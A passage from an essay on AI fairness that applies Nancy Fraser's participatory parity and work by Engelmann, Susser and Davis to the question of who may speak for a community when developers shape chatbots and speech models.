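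The criticism is stronger for portrayals of a group's values than for factual mistakes. If a story describes a Xhosa dance as a food, the developer can correct the mistake without a theory of justice. Engelmann and Susser allow for this by treating inaccuracy as a possible sign of injustice, but they deny that correcting the inaccuracy is always enough.

### Participating as peers

One proposal is to replace accuracy with participatory parity, a standard from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. In Fraser's view, justice requires social arrangements that let all adults "interact with one another as peers". To do so, people need enough money and other resources, and institutions that don't treat them as inferior.

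Fraser argues that money and equal standing don't guarantee each other. In her 1996 lecture *Social Justice*, she gives the example of a Black Wall Street banker who has plenty of money but can't get a taxi to stop for him. Conversely, a skilled white factory worker can lose his job after a speculative merger even though nobody looks down on him for his race or sex.

Fraser's test for injustice is whether laws, customs or institutions stop people from taking part as equals, which outsiders can check. The test doesn't depend on a psychological theory about whether an insult has damaged anyone's self-image, and it doesn't require a description of the group's identity. In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser (2000) warns that demanding respect for a group's authentic identity pressures members to conform and hides their struggles over who may represent them. She wants institutions to recognise each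 member as a full partner in society.

Suppose the leaders of a religious community ask a developer to have its chatbot tell married women that they need their husbands' permission to take a job. The leaders may be describing the community's rule correctly, so a developer who cared only about accuracy might agree. Under Fraser's standard, the leaders would have to show both that the chatbot's current answers deny members equal standing in the wider society and that the change wouldn't lower anyone's standing, inside the community or outside it. Their request fails the second test because it would lower the women's standing. The chatbot could still tell people what the leaders teach and mention that some members disagree.

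Engelmann and Susser quote Fraser's view that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method". Any measure would have to assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is what keeps people from participating as peers. For example, a developer might check that a model uses equally flattering words for every group. Davis's work suggests an objection, since calling women nurturing is flattering but can still keep them out of other roles. The developer could revise the measure, but someone could challenge the new one in the same way. People therefore have to argue the question in public.

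This shows that a score can't be conclusive, but it can still be good evidence. If a speech recogniser fails elderly Māori speakers twice as often as other people, those speakers plainly face an obstacle that the others don't.

A greater difficulty is that Engelmann and Susser want people to settle these questions "collectively, as equals", but the people who most need the standard are not yet equals. Educated members of a group will probably argue its case most effectively, which brings back Táíwò's problem. In *Subjectivity, Redistribution & Recognition*, Blunden (2005) notes a related gap in Fraser's theory between the social movement that makes the claim and the individuals for whom it claims parity. Somebody still has to decide whether the movement speaks for those individuals.

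### Using an idea without claiming a mandate

All these arguments cast doubt on claims about what a group thinks, but they cast much less doubt on using an idea that came from some of its members. A small group of women chose the term "sexual harassment", and nobody surveyed American women first. Other women could judge for themselves whether the term fitted their experience. Even if some disliked it, it was no less useful to the rest.

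Repairing a gap in shared concepts therefore often doesn't require anyone to speak for a whole community. Second Life's members warned that a parole department's therapist might pass on what a client said. A developer can check that warning and use it even if most parolees have never thought about it. Similarly, a platform can test whether the Uli activists' idea of directed abuse helps it find posts that drive women offline.

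Other decisions require a mandate. Outsiders who want to use a sacred recording need permission from whoever has authority over it, even if they understand the word *tapu* well. A rule that a chatbot should call all members of a group by a certain name needs wide support among them, because it also affects members who prefer another name. The same applies to anything a company publishes as the community's own view.

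*On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis, 2018) describes a risk in freely adopting concepts, whoever coined them. Powerful people may detach a marginalised group's ideas from those who developed them, then use the ideas mostly for their own benefit. A parole office might learn about post-incarceration syndrome from former prisoners and add it to a risk score as a reason to supervise them more closely. That would count as uptake by the usual definition, but it would leave the former prisoners worse off. They need some say over how the office uses the idea, even if they can't speak for every parolee.

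It also still matters who takes part, because a project can adopt only the concepts that somebody offers. A partial panel is usually better than none, but a company may treat it as complete and stop looking for missing views. An honest record of authorship makes that harder. If the project credits a guideline to five Kannada speakers who all regularly used chatbots, other speakers can see whose experience is missing and propose changes. If itKpresents the guideline as the values of the Kannada-speaking community, anyone who objects must first explain why she disagrees with her own people. A farm worker who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to read either version, so the project would need to go to her, as Flint's residents did when they took test kits to their neighbours.
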